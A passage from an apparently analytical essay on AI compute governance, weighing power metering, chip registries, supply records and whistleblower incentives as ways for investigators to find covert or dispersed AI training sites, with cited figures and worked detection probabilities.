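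Total energy use also has limits as evidence at sites investigators already know about. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson and colleagues calculated how much hidden work a meter could fail to rule out when the owner had declared other work. Their measurements on A100 chips gave a worst case of 116% of the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work. One actual schedule hid at least 41%. Under the strictest extra conditions, which included being able to rerun the declared work and observe how the chips operate, the bound fell to 5.9%. These results support using meters alongside inspections and declarations, but not in place of them.

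Scher and Thiergart prefer to track the chips. They argue that a 6 MW site, their figure for 5,000 H100s, uses too little power to stand out, and that a country with the chips could hide one. They also point out that over 80% of data center electricity went to work other than AI, so if investigators inspected every data center, most would be the wrong ones. Fewer than 20 factories make the relevant chips, so investigators would have far fewer places to watch. Their argument gets stronger as chips become more efficient. Computing per watt was improving by about 1.6 times a year, and at that pace a training run of fixed size would need only a quarter of the power after three years.

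They still recommend monitoring data center construction as well as chips, and think that a focus on data centers may be enough for domestic rules. The main adversary they consider is a foreign state that controls its own electricity records. A domestic regulator can ask the utility about every 6 MW customer, so a site of that size is not hidden from the regulator in the same way, even if its purpose is unclear.

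Rahman, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, goes further, arguing that small enough sites escape electrical and thermal detection. The argument is most convincing for sites well below 1 MW, which can run on an ordinary business's grid connection, and weaker at 5 MW, where a site normally needs its own.

Harack and colleagues assume the harder case, in which dispersed training works with little loss, and conclude that rules must cover small data centers too. They also explain that a search for sites can never fully clear a country, because verifying that something is not happening often means checking every way it could happen.

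### Using chip records and insiders to shorten the list

Chip records could make the power search much easier by reducing the number of buildings to check. Suppose shipping, customs and purchase records identify 500 of the 5,000 facilities as possibly holding AI chips, and 15 of the 20 training sites are among them. The odds that a listed facility is a training site are then 15 to 485, or about 1 to 32. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the meter test would flag about 14 of the training sites and five other facilities. About 75% of the flagged facilities would be training sites, compared with 28% without the list.

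Results would probably be worse in practice, for two reasons. First, facilities with AI chips are also the most likely to run fine-tuning and large batches of requests, which can look like training, so the false-alarm rate would probably be higher on the list than in the whole population. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, only about 23% of the flagged sites would actually be training sites. Second, the list misses five training sites. Owners who wanted to stay hidden would try to obtain chips without leaving records, and if they succeeded, the list could miss most of the 20.

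*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) gives a rough size for that gap. Of 20.2 million AI chips produced, 15.7 million can be traced to the company that owns them. Much of the remainder can probably be traced too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. The 20-site run needs 100,000 H100s, about a tenth of the missing chips if those are as powerful as H100s. Ownership records also do not show which building a chip is in.

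A registry that recorded each chip's location would help more. Harack and colleagues describe one that could work with occasional physical inspections and identify each chip by something as simple as a photograph of glitter glued to it. If the law required owners to register large groups of AI chips, an unregistered cluster would itself be a violation, and inspectors would not have to connect it to the other 19 sites.

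Investigators can learn of a site from an insider, without any technical search. Installing and maintaining equipment in 20 places takes more people than in one, and Rahman argues that exposure to whistleblowers grows with the number of sites. Suppose each of 20 sites involves ten people, and each person has a 1% chance of reporting it. The chance of at least one report is then 87%, compared with 26% for a single large site with 30 people.

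The weak point in that calculation is how much each person knows. A technician who replaces servers in one building may have no idea that the other 19 exist, and AI chips are not unusual in a data center. The few people who plan the whole run are more likely to report it, but a state can watch or intimidate them. Wasil and colleagues suggest interviewing employees regularly, in case an employer prevents them from contacting the authorities.

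Money may persuade some of them. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their information. In a 2016 case against Merrill Lynch, three people shared $83 million after a $415 million settlement. Rahman describes a bill that the US Senate had already passed, which would create a similar program for illegal chip exports, and proposes extending the idea to unauthorized training. A tip that names one address would raise the odds that the building is a training site far more than a flat load could, and investigators could check it with a single visit.
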